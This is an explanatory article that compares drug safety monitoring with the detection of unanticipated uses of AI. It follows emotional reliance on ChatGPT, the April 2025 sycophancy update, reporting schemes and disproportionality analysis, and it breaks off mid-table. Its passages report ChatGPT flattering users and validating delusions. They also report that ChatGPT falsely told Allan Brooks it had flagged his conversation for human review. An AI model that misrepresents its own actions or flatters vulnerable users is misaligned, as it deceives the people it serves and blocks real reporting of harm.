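# Detecting Unanticipated Uses of AI Systems: What Drug Safety Monitoring Can Teach

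## What an unanticipated use is, and how emotional reliance on ChatGPT came to notice

General-purpose AI systems carry out many kinds of task from instructions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, is one of the most widely used. People write, program and study with it, and they also use it in ways that OpenAI neither planned for nor tested. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem since the 1960s, because once a medicine is on sale, more people take it, for longer and for more reasons, than in the trials before its approval. Pharmacovigilance, or drug safety monitoring, is the practice of looking for what those trials missed. Some of its methods may help to find unexpected uses of AI systems early, although differences between chatbots and medicines affect nearly all of these methods.

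An unanticipated use is a way of using a deployed system that its maker did not plan for, test for or measure at release. It may be good, harmless or harmful. The example with the fullest public record is emotional reliance, which means depending on an AI system for comfort, companionship or support so much that it may displace other people or activities.

### Use, malfunction, misuse and harm

A malfunction is a failure at something the maker meant the system to do, as when a lawyer asks ChatGPT for precedents and it invents a court case. Deliberate misuse is knowingly using the system for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening because he has nobody else to talk to breaks no rule, and the chatbot may be working as its designers intended.

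A use can spread widely without causing harm. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety document for a model released in 2024, states that social relationships with an AI might benefit lonely people but might also affect healthy relationships.

A reviewer can often detect a malfunction from a single reply, or misuse from a single request. Emotional reliance may show only over many conversations, because each one can look harmless on its own.

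OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance in a safety document but did little to follow up on it. The company set risk thresholds for four dangers: cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. To test persuasion by voice, it surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later. For emotional reliance, it had a few remarks overheard in testing and an intention to study the matter further. Emotional reliance still counts as an unanticipated use here because the definition depends on planning and measurement. A company can miss the growth of a risk it has described but doesn't measure, just as it can miss one that nobody thought of.

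### Why testing before release misses such uses

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a failed update, describes how the company vetted new versions of ChatGPT at the time. Staff ran the model on prepared test questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced model designers also talked with it at length, a step the company called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though staff also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users.

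Prepared questions cover only the uses that somebody thought to ask about. Designers can judge tone, but they are at work and have not come to the chatbot for company. The A/B test involves real users, but its averages can hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose a change leads one user in a thousand to depend on the chatbot, and each of these people sends 50 more messages a week. The average across all users then rises by only 0.05 messages a week, which is easy to overlook. Even if someone notices the rise, it looks like success, because dependent users come back more often and probably give good ratings. The test may also end before a dependence that takes months to form can appear.

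OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance in early 2025, but it acknowledged that their work was not yet part of its process for deciding on launches.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts on the largest Reddit forum about the chatbot, gives a more general reason. Evaluators who study AI in education or health care can decide in advance what to measure, but with nearly a billion users, some effects will fall outside any list made beforehand. Better tests, some of which OpenAI has since added, would reduce the number of surprises, but someone must notice a use before anyone can write a test for it.

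### How drug safety came to watch medicines after approval

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Nobody had adequately tested the drug's effect on a foetus. Two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently noticed malformed limbs in babies whose mothers had taken it. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after it had harmed thousands of children.

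In 1963 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), responded with a resolution on rapidly sharing information about adverse drug reactions. According to a history of the field by the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance and Drug Information Centre, the resolution invited member states to collect this information systematically, especially after a medicine was released to the public. Ten countries started a joint monitoring programme in 1968. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden coordinates the programme, which had 178 members, including 22 associates, by November 2023.

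Better trials alone could not have removed the need for this monitoring. Trials often leave out pregnant women, children and people with several illnesses, and many end before slow effects appear. They are also often too small to detect rare reactions. If a drug causes a reaction in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that a trial with *n* patients contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a reaction in one patient out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including a case. To be 95% sure of seeing one, the trial needs about 3/*p* patients, here 30,000. Even then, one case proves little if the event also happens to people who never took the drug. Loneliness and depression also occur in people who never use chatbots, so every attempt to link them to chatbots will face the same problem.

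Monitoring after approval therefore begins with the spontaneous report, an unsolicited account of a suspected harm from a user, relative or professional. Reports may add up to a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a product and an event strongly enough to be worth checking, but does not prove cause. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* describes a signal as essentially a hypothesis that justifies further assessment, and includes signals of benefit as well as harm. One report is usually not enough. The number needed depends on how serious the event is and how good the information is, according to the WHO wording that Caduff-Janosa (2013) taught on a course for the centre. She lists clinical studies, conferences and the news media among the sources of signals.

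To turn a count of events into a rate, analysts also need the exposure, meaning how many people use the product and how much they use it. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from April 2025, gives a figure of 500 million weekly users. Together these numbers give a rate of about one case per ten million users, which means almost nothing because the reporters cannot have found every case, some of the crises might have happened anyway, and the 500 million include both people who asked one question in a week and people who talked to the chatbot all night.

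### Matching drug concepts to AI

| Drug safety | Nearest match in AI | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | A particular version of a model, inside a product such as ChatGPT | The maker can change the model while the name stays the same |
| Dose | Messages, hours or days of use | Nobody has established a normal or a safe amount |
| Indication (the purpose for which a regulator approved the drug) | The purposes for which the maker designed and tested the system | A general-purpose system has no closed list of purposes |
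| Adverse event (anything bad that happens after a person takes the drug, whatever the cause) | Something bad that happens during or after use, such as a break with friends | It often has no diagnosis and no clear date |
| Prescriber | None; the user decides, within limits that the maker sets | No professional knows why the person uses the system or checks on them later |

The product's instability is perhaps the most awkward of these for anyone pooling reports. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, so two people who complained about "GPT-4o" a few months apart may have been describing noticeably different products. OpenAI also retires whole models quickly. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and left ChatGPT in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the date GPT-5.1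 left too. A medicine keeps its composition for decades, so reports about it can accumulate. Changes to a chatbot do have dates, however, so analysts can compare what users did before and after each one.

A prescriber records why the patient takes the drug, knows something about the patient's other problems, and is often the person who files the report. Chatbots have no equivalent of the prescriber, so when a lonely person uses one heavily, there are no case notes to show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

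Off-label use means prescribing an approved drug for a purpose, patient group or dose that its approval does not cover. The written approval makes that boundary fairly clear, but ChatGPT has no such document, so its unanticipated uses are harder to define. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the purpose as helping people make progress, learn something new and solve problems, which excludes hardly anything. Its examples include a pep talk before a hard conversation with one's boss. A more usable boundary is what the maker tested and measured at release, though outsiders can draw it only as far as the maker publishes its tests.

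Dose is an easier problem, because drug safety monitoring has dealt with it before. For medicines still in trials, when the right dose may not be settled, the glossary of the Global Health Network (2016) counts harmful and unintended responses at any dose as adverse reactions, so long as a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. That rule would have to apply to chatbots permanently.

### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT, 2024 to 2026

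Most of the dates in this history come from OpenAI's publications. The main source for discussions inside the company is the Times investigation, and the two accounts do not agree on every point.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and its system card on 8 August. The card has a passage of about 300 words on "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance" (anthropomorphization means ascribing human qualities to things). In early tests, OpenAI had seen people use language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these instances seemed benign, but called for longer studies with more varied users and independent researchers. It also noted that a human-like voice could heighten the effect and that a memory for personal details could foster dependence.

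Some newspapers wrote about chatbots as therapists in late 2024, mostly through personal stories. Dai and colleagues later calculated that forum posts could have triggered an alert about the trend in October 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI published a four-week experiment on how a chatbot's design affects its users emotionally, so at least some of its staff were studying the question.

The Times reported that by that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had begun to receive strange emails from people describing conversations with ChatGPT in which they had felt understood as never before. The Decoder's summary treated these emails as a warning despite their praise, because the chatbot was confirming delusions, helping people to contact ghosts and, in some cases, assisting with plans for suicide. The emails were close to what drug safety monitoring calls spontaneous reports, except that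 people who send in such reports suspect that something has gone wrong, whereas these writers were delighted.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users. By OpenAI's account it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The new version had done well in the prepared tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but managers went with the results of the prepared and A/B tests.

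By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The Times account of the same days is harsher. According to The Decoder, the version that won the A/B tests was labelled "HH" internally, and it won because users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone tried it, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead for the sake of engagement. OpenAI says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If the newspaper is right, staff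 had identified the fault by name before launch, and the failure was more in the decision to release than in detection. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right from what either side has published. In both accounts, people who talked with the model at length were uneasy about it while the measurements were favourable.

The update was a malfunction, and OpenAI removed it within days, but people still used ChatGPT for personal advice, which is what had made the update dangerous. On 2 May OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how "people have started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice". The company said it had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. The March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. Dai and colleagues point out that in June OpenAI updated the voice mode to express emotions such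 as empathy more convincingly.

On 4 August, three months after the rollback, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In the same post, OpenAI said it does not measure success by time spent, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. People also return to a product because they have come to depend on it, so return visits cannot distinguish usefulness from dependence.

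GPT-5 arrived on 7 August and replaced the older models in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that consumer accounts had no transition period. Many complaints were practical, about disrupted work routines, but others read like grief. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces a post in which one user wrote of an earlier model, "that was my only friend". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that another user, whose post drew 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression.

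Dai and colleagues found 1,332 Reddit posts between 7 and 14 August that complained about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 406 of them, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement, whereas OpenAI had counted such use in only about 2% of messages. The two percentages measure different things, and people who feel bereaved are surely more likely to post than people who have lost help with spreadsheets. Still, the sudden switch worked as an unplanned experiment. When OpenAI took the product away from everyone at once, the people most attached to it became visible, as they had not been in any satisfaction score. Their distress is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether the attachment had harmed them.

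Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and by 12 August all of them had it again, according to Willison. Between those dates, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt different from, and stronger than, their attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" it for about a year, as quoted by Daring Fireball. The tracking would therefore have begun around the time of the system card. That is hard to reconcile with the statement in May that personal advice had not been a primary focus, and with a switch that gave attached users no warning. One team at OpenAI may have tracked the attachment without the people who planned the launch knowing about it, as the company's admission about its research on emotional reliance suggests.

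Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) listed life advice, coaching and support beside search, coding and writing as things people turn to ChatGPT for. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, and described the concerning pattern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. From that date, emotional reliance no longer fits the definition of an unanticipated use, at least for OpenAI's new models. The change came more than fourteen months after the system card and more than seventeen months after the release of GPT-4o.

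Some users were still attached to GPT-4o after OpenAI brought it back. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time giving two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and they protested again, partly because they found its successor cold.

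## Reports sent in by users, families and clinicians

People emailed Sam Altman, posted on Reddit and spoke to newspaper reporters about their own or a relative's attachment to ChatGPT. Nobody gathered these accounts in one place, asked for missing details or compared them. Drug regulators routinely do all three, so their systems are a guide to what a similar system for AI would need and where it would probably fall short.

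### How a drug regulator handles a report

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports from anyone. Suppose a man notices that his wife has become withdrawn and tearful since she started a new tablet. He can report this without showing that the tablet caused the change. According to MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction*, his report should include the suspected drug and reaction, some details about his wife and his own details. Doses, dates and the outcome are useful if he knows them.

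After a report arrives, MHRA staff acknowledge it, enter it in a database and check the entry for accuracy, according to the agency's undated guide *Pharmacovigilance*. In September 2026 the MHRA processed 97% of first reports within 24 hours, against a target of 90%.

Someone must also translate the husband's words into standard terms. Large databases code reactions with MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, and drugs with another dictionary, WHODrug. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found 24,537 MedDRA terms in use across four databases. Without such coding, "tearful", "low" and "not herself" would look like unrelated complaints. Reports about AI have no agreed vocabulary of this kind.

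Software then looks for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often, and MHRA staff review fatal and serious reports every week. The MHRA tells people who send in a report that a team of doctors, pharmacists and scientists weighs the reports against clinical trials, the medical literature and data from other regulators. If the team confirms a new side effect, the agency usually adds a warning, lowers the dose or restricts who may take the drug, and it rarely withdraws the drug.

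The wife may also tell her doctor, who files a second report on the same case. The MHRA can link the two, but duplicates remain a serious problem in VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which collects reports from national agencies. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) tested a new program for finding duplicates. It compares two reports at a time and gives more weight to a match on a rare drug than to a match on paracetamol. Of the pairs of drug reports it marked as duplicates, 54% were correct, compared with 41% for an older method. It found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set.

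Duplicate chatbot reports would probably be harder to identify. Most reports would name one of a few products, so a shared product would be weak evidence that two reports describe the same case, and a dependence that grows over months has no clear starting date to compare. Reports about different people are also likely to be mistaken for duplicates. Barrett and colleagues point out that vaccination campaigns produce many near-identical reports about different people, because similar patients receive the same vaccine at about the same time. A bad chatbot update that reaches everyone in one week would also produce many near-identical reports.

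VigiBase contained 44 million reports in January 2026. The US FDA has been processing about 6 million a year, though these cover vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco products and animal food as well as drugs. In March 2026 it began moving them from seven databases into one, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that the FDA has not made clear how it will check the reports' credibility at that speed.

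Consumers can be the main source of reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines, consumers had sent 53% of the reports in the FDA's drug database and 41% of those in VigiBase. In Japan, where the system relies on health professionals, consumers sent 7% and doctors 71%. According to YCC Wales, patients, parents and carers were the largest group of reporters in Wales in 2024/25, sending 30% of reports. The mix depends a good deal on how a country sets up its system. A system for AI could therefore rely mainly on users and their families, but it would have no prescriber to ask for details missing from a report.

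### Under-reporting and publicity

Most adverse reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), the usual source for this claim, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. If 82% of reactions go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 reactions, compared with 5,000 if 98% do.

The review is twenty years old, and reporting has become easier since. According to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Heart Diseases*, almost all computer systems in British general practice now include the Yellow Card form, but the MHRA has no estimates of under-reporting for the heart conditions in question. It is therefore unclear how much the easier forms have helped. Professionals can also start to report less often, and the agency once had to publish an appeal, MHRA's *Yellow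 Card*, asking doctors, nurses and pharmacists to reverse a fall in their reports.

Publicity increases reporting. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid hormone tablet sold in New Zealand changed the inactive ingredients but kept the same hormone. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. It then received more than 1,400 in 18 months, as newspapers and television covered patients' complaints (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009). Some patients may have had real trouble with the change, but the tablets alone can't explain a two-thousandfold rise in the rate of reporting.

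A sudden increase in a product's use can also fill much of a database with reports about it. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that reports about Covid-19 vaccines make up 57.8% of VAERS, the American database for vaccine reports. Those vaccines were given in enormous numbers and received intense public attention at the same time, so we can't tell from the reports alone how much each contributed.

Both problems would affect reports about chatbots. A newspaper investigation into emotional reliance would prompt people to report cases that had begun months earlier, and the number of reports would jump even if nothing about the chatbot had changed. Each late report could still be accurate and useful, but together they would be a poor guide to whether the problem was growing.

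### Allan Brooks's attempt to report his own case

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini, and then tried to tell OpenAI what had happened. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until a few months earlier, studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

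Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he asked again some hours later, it told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation for human review or see whether any automatic system has flagged it.

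An invented reporting channel is worse than none, because people who believe they have already reported a problem have no reason to report it again. Brooks was suspicious, so he also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored about him. He objected and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply explained in general terms why chatbots make mistakes and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again nobody addressed the details.

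His emails would have met the minimum for a Yellow Card, since they identified the person harmed, the reporter, the product and the suspected effect. The transcripts were also much better evidence than most drug reports contain. A thumbs-down rates only a single reply, so a user can't use it to explain that a million words of conversation, taken together, did harm.

Software might have caught the case without Brooks's help. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. In an interview, he said this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). His analysis is good evidence that the tools could recognise the pattern, but weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations at the time. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an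 earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, but it did not mention a new way to report harm.

This is one case, and Adler is a critic of OpenAI. But the evidence includes emails and transcripts, and OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT's promises were false. Adler also accepts that support staff face a huge volume of messages and that many are not equipped to help users in crisis. Drug regulators avoid this problem by handling reports of harm separately from customer service, with different staff and a different form.

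### A proposal for collecting reports about AI

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose something close to a Yellow Card scheme for AI. (Jessica Dai also led the study of r/ChatGPT.) People who interact with a particular AI system would report specific experiences they thought harmful or wrong. An administrator would combine the reports as they came in to learn how the system behaved and for whom. Certain results would lead to action, such as investigating the system or reverting to an earlier version. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

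The administrator could be the system's maker, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government agency or a charity. OpenAI, for instance, knows when it changed ChatGPT, can gather more data quickly and can fix the product, but it could also ignore the results or keep them private. A hospital that collects its doctors' complaints about note-taking software cannot rewrite the software, but it can press the supplier for changes and warn staff. An outside body can bring publicity or legal pressure, but it knows little beyond what people report, and its funding may run out. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension for checking Uber drivers' pay, which won praise but no longer exists.

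The maker's conflict of interest is especially strong for emotional reliance, because people who depend on a chatbot come back often and some of them pay. An outside body would avoid the worst of this conflict if it received the reports and could demand data from the company, roughly as drug regulators do.

Dai and colleagues argue that three existing methods do not do this job:

- **Incident databases** collect news stories about every sort of AI system. One entry concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition, which is a story about the police more than about how the software behaves. Adding up such entries gives little detail about any one product.
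- **Bug bounties**, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, usually deal with each flaw separately and don't look for patterns across many reports.
- **Usage clustering** means grouping conversations by topic, as Anthropic does with a system called Clio. It can turn up uses nobody expected, but it draws on all conversations, so it lacks the user's judgement that something went wrong.

The last objection cuts both ways. Clustering also covers people who are content with a harmful habit, and they would never file a report.

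The argument for aggregating reports rests partly on a comparison of two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must answer it. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in those complaints, although academics later found troubling patterns in them. Analysts of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, routinely look for patterns. After doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people vaccinated against Covid-19, an analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. This success was limited, because individual doctors raised the alarm before the analysts did.

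Social media can serve as an informal channel for reporting problems. During the sycophancy episode of April 2025, OpenAI could see from likes and reposts on Twitter how many users shared the same complaint. Reddit threads from around the same time described relatives who had fallen into spiritual delusions over weeks of use, but these didn't get as quick a response. Dai and colleagues suggest that Reddit stories come across as individual misfortunes, while a flood of funny screenshots looks like a fault in the product. They acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix than a bad update. They overstate the case in writing that OpenAI has published nothing that explicitly addresses the problem, since its August 2025 post did. Slow harm to a few people, such as emotional reliance, is unlikely to go viral.

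A formal scheme would have its own problems. People might organise to flood it with complaints, as they flood films and games with bad reviews, and others might never hear of it.

### What incident databases can count

Until such a scheme exists, anyone who wants to know whether a harm is growing must rely largely on the news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined two databases built mainly from news reports. The AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents in 2026, takes articles from volunteers, and human editors sort them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news automatically and had 9,218 incidents. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later may count as a new incident.

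Both databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events with an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk. A suicide followed by a lawsuit has a good chance of being included, while a gradual withdrawal from friends has almost no chance because no single event in it would make a news story.

The totals are also hard to interpret, because they can rise without the product becoming more dangerous. Suppose people have *E* opportunities to come to harm, each with a probability *h* of harm, and a fraction *r* of the harmful events gets into the database. The count is then about *r* × *E* × *h*. It doubles if chatbots become twice as dangerous, but also if twice as many people use them or if greater interest from journalists doubles *r*.

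Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for one harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support on the subject. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, the number of entries understated the number of instances. Its 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries that covered large groups of people or chatbots.

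The researchers therefore built their estimate from other figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to all American chatbot users, and applied the rates of good and bad responses in OpenAI's tests to all chatbots. By this estimate, the relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

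Separating exposure from harm is the right approach, and it reverses the impression a raw count would give, but the answer is shaky. The improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult test conversations, and the 0.15% figure is from October 2025 but was applied to both years. In the researchers' own model, the probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation had fallen was only 59%. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

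A more basic limit for detecting unanticipated uses is that an analyst must name a harm before estimating its trend. Mengesha and colleagues state that their method will not identify new ways in which harm arises. It can track emotional reliance now that people know about it, but it could not have discovered it in 2024.

### Who would report emotional reliance

Users who are happy with a chatbot, like those who wrote to Altman, will not report emotional reliance as a harm. Brooks complained only after he had stopped believing ChatGPT. If he had received a report form during those three weeks, he might have used it to announce his discovery. Reports from users will therefore tend to come late, from people who have recovered or whose chatbot has changed. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, many attached users complained about losing it. An analyst who took those complaints at face value would conclude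 that the removal was the harm, when it was the remedy.

Relatives are more promising, because a husband or a parent may notice skipped meals, lost sleep or abandoned friendships while the user still feels fine. Dai and colleagues include loved ones among those who could report on ChatGPT, and give the example of someone whose partner has been called a "chosen one" by a chatbot for two weeks. But relatives seldom see the conversations, they may blame the chatbot for a depression that came first, and the loneliest users may have no relative close enough to notice.

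Clinicians can judge whether someone is ill, but each will see few cases. If one chatbot user in a thousand became dependent, a family doctor with 2,000 patients, half of them users, would have one such patient on average. That patient might never mention the chatbot, and the doctor might never ask about it. A psychiatrist would see more cases, but mostly severe ones.

These reports would over-represent crises, former users and people with attentive families. They might be enough to show that the problem exists and what it looks like, but they would be poor evidence of how common it is. A useful reporting form would record which product and version the person used, for how many hours a day and since when, what else changed in that period, and whether they agreed to share the conversations.

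### What the law requires companies to report

The Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about medical devices, including software, apps and AI (NHS Scotland, *Yellow Card Scheme*, 2026). But OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a medical device, so its use as a therapist falls outside the scheme's usual scope. AI laws also leave much of this gap open.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws require these companies to report only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires them to publish the reports. Companies have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). *New York RAISE Act* also mentions a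 similar Illinois law, SB 315, due to take effect at the start of 2027. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A thousand people each becoming isolated over a year would not meet this definition. SB 53 also provides for members of the public to report incidents to the state, but the same definition applies.

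The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to a person's health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so a suicide or a psychotic episode could count. Growing dependence without a diagnosis probably would not, and Mengesha and colleagues complain that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The Act's separate duty to report incidents with high-risk systems begins once the provider has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, whereas a Yellow Card report requires only a suspicion.

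The EU also requires companies to keep monitoring their most capable models after release, under the code of practice that accompanies the Act. The code does not specify a method of analysis, so a company could meet this duty without counting dependent users.

Laws on companion chatbots address the subject more directly but concentrate on suicide. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human, but it does not require incident reports. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, which may well include ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must describe to the state each year their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and report how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those counts will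 not include someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day but never mentions suicide.

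## Finding patterns in reports by disproportionality analysis

If a public scheme collected 40,000 reports about chatbots, a small team could not read them all closely and could easily miss a complaint that appeared a few dozen times. Drug regulators had the same problem with their own databases, and in the late 1990s some began to screen reports routinely by computer. Their usual method is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of all reports. The method doesn't need figures on how many people use the product, which makes it attractive to anyone outside an AI company but also causes most of its problems.

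### The two-by-two table and the four measures

The analyst picks one product and one event, then sorts the reports into four groups by whether they mention the product and whether they mention the event. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 of 40,000 reports concern a chatbot's voice feature, and 60 of those mention dependence. The other 38,000 concern everything else the chatbot does, and 380 of those mention dependence.

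| | Names dependence | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice feature | *a* = 60 | *b* = 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | *c* = 380 | *d* = 37,620 | 38,000 |
| Total | 440 | 39,560 | *N* = 40,000 |

Dependence appears in 3% of the voice reports and 1% of the others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first percentage by the second, which gives 3.0. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the odds of dependence in the voice reports (60 to 1,940) by the odds in the others (380 to 37,620), which gives about 3.06. The two ratios are close when the event is rare among the reports.

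The other two measures start from an expected count. Dependence appears in 440 of all 40,000 reports, or 1.1%. At that rate, it would appear in 22 of the 2,000 voice reports. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count, so each increase of 1 in the IC means that ratio doubles. With 60 reports observed and 22 expected, the IC is 1.45. A common version adds 0.5 to both counts first, which lowers the result to 1.43.

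That half makes almost no difference here, but it matters a lot when counts are small. Suppose a new feature has only one report, and it names dependence. The expected count is about 0.011, so one report is 91 times as many as expected. Adding a half to both counts cuts the ratio to 2.9. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results from small counts towards "no difference". A database with thousands of products and events contains many such chance results, and without shrinkage they would fill the top of any list ranked by this ratio.

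The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) uses the whole database to determine how much to shrink each pair's ratio. The analyst assumes that the count for each pair of product and event varies by chance around λ × *E*, where *E* is the expected count and λ is the pair's underlying reporting ratio. Software first estimates from all the pairs how common different values of λ are. It then combines this pattern with the pair's own count to get a range of plausible values for λ, and takes their geometric mean. A pair with one report ends up near the typical value for the database, while a pair with hundreds of reports stays close to its own ratio. The table above isn't enough to calculate the EBGM for the voice feature, because the calculation also needs data on every other pair.

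*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds that analysts most often use. Nearly all rely on the lower end of an interval around the estimate, to allow for chance.

| Measure | Formula | Usual threshold | Voice feature |
|---|---|---|---|
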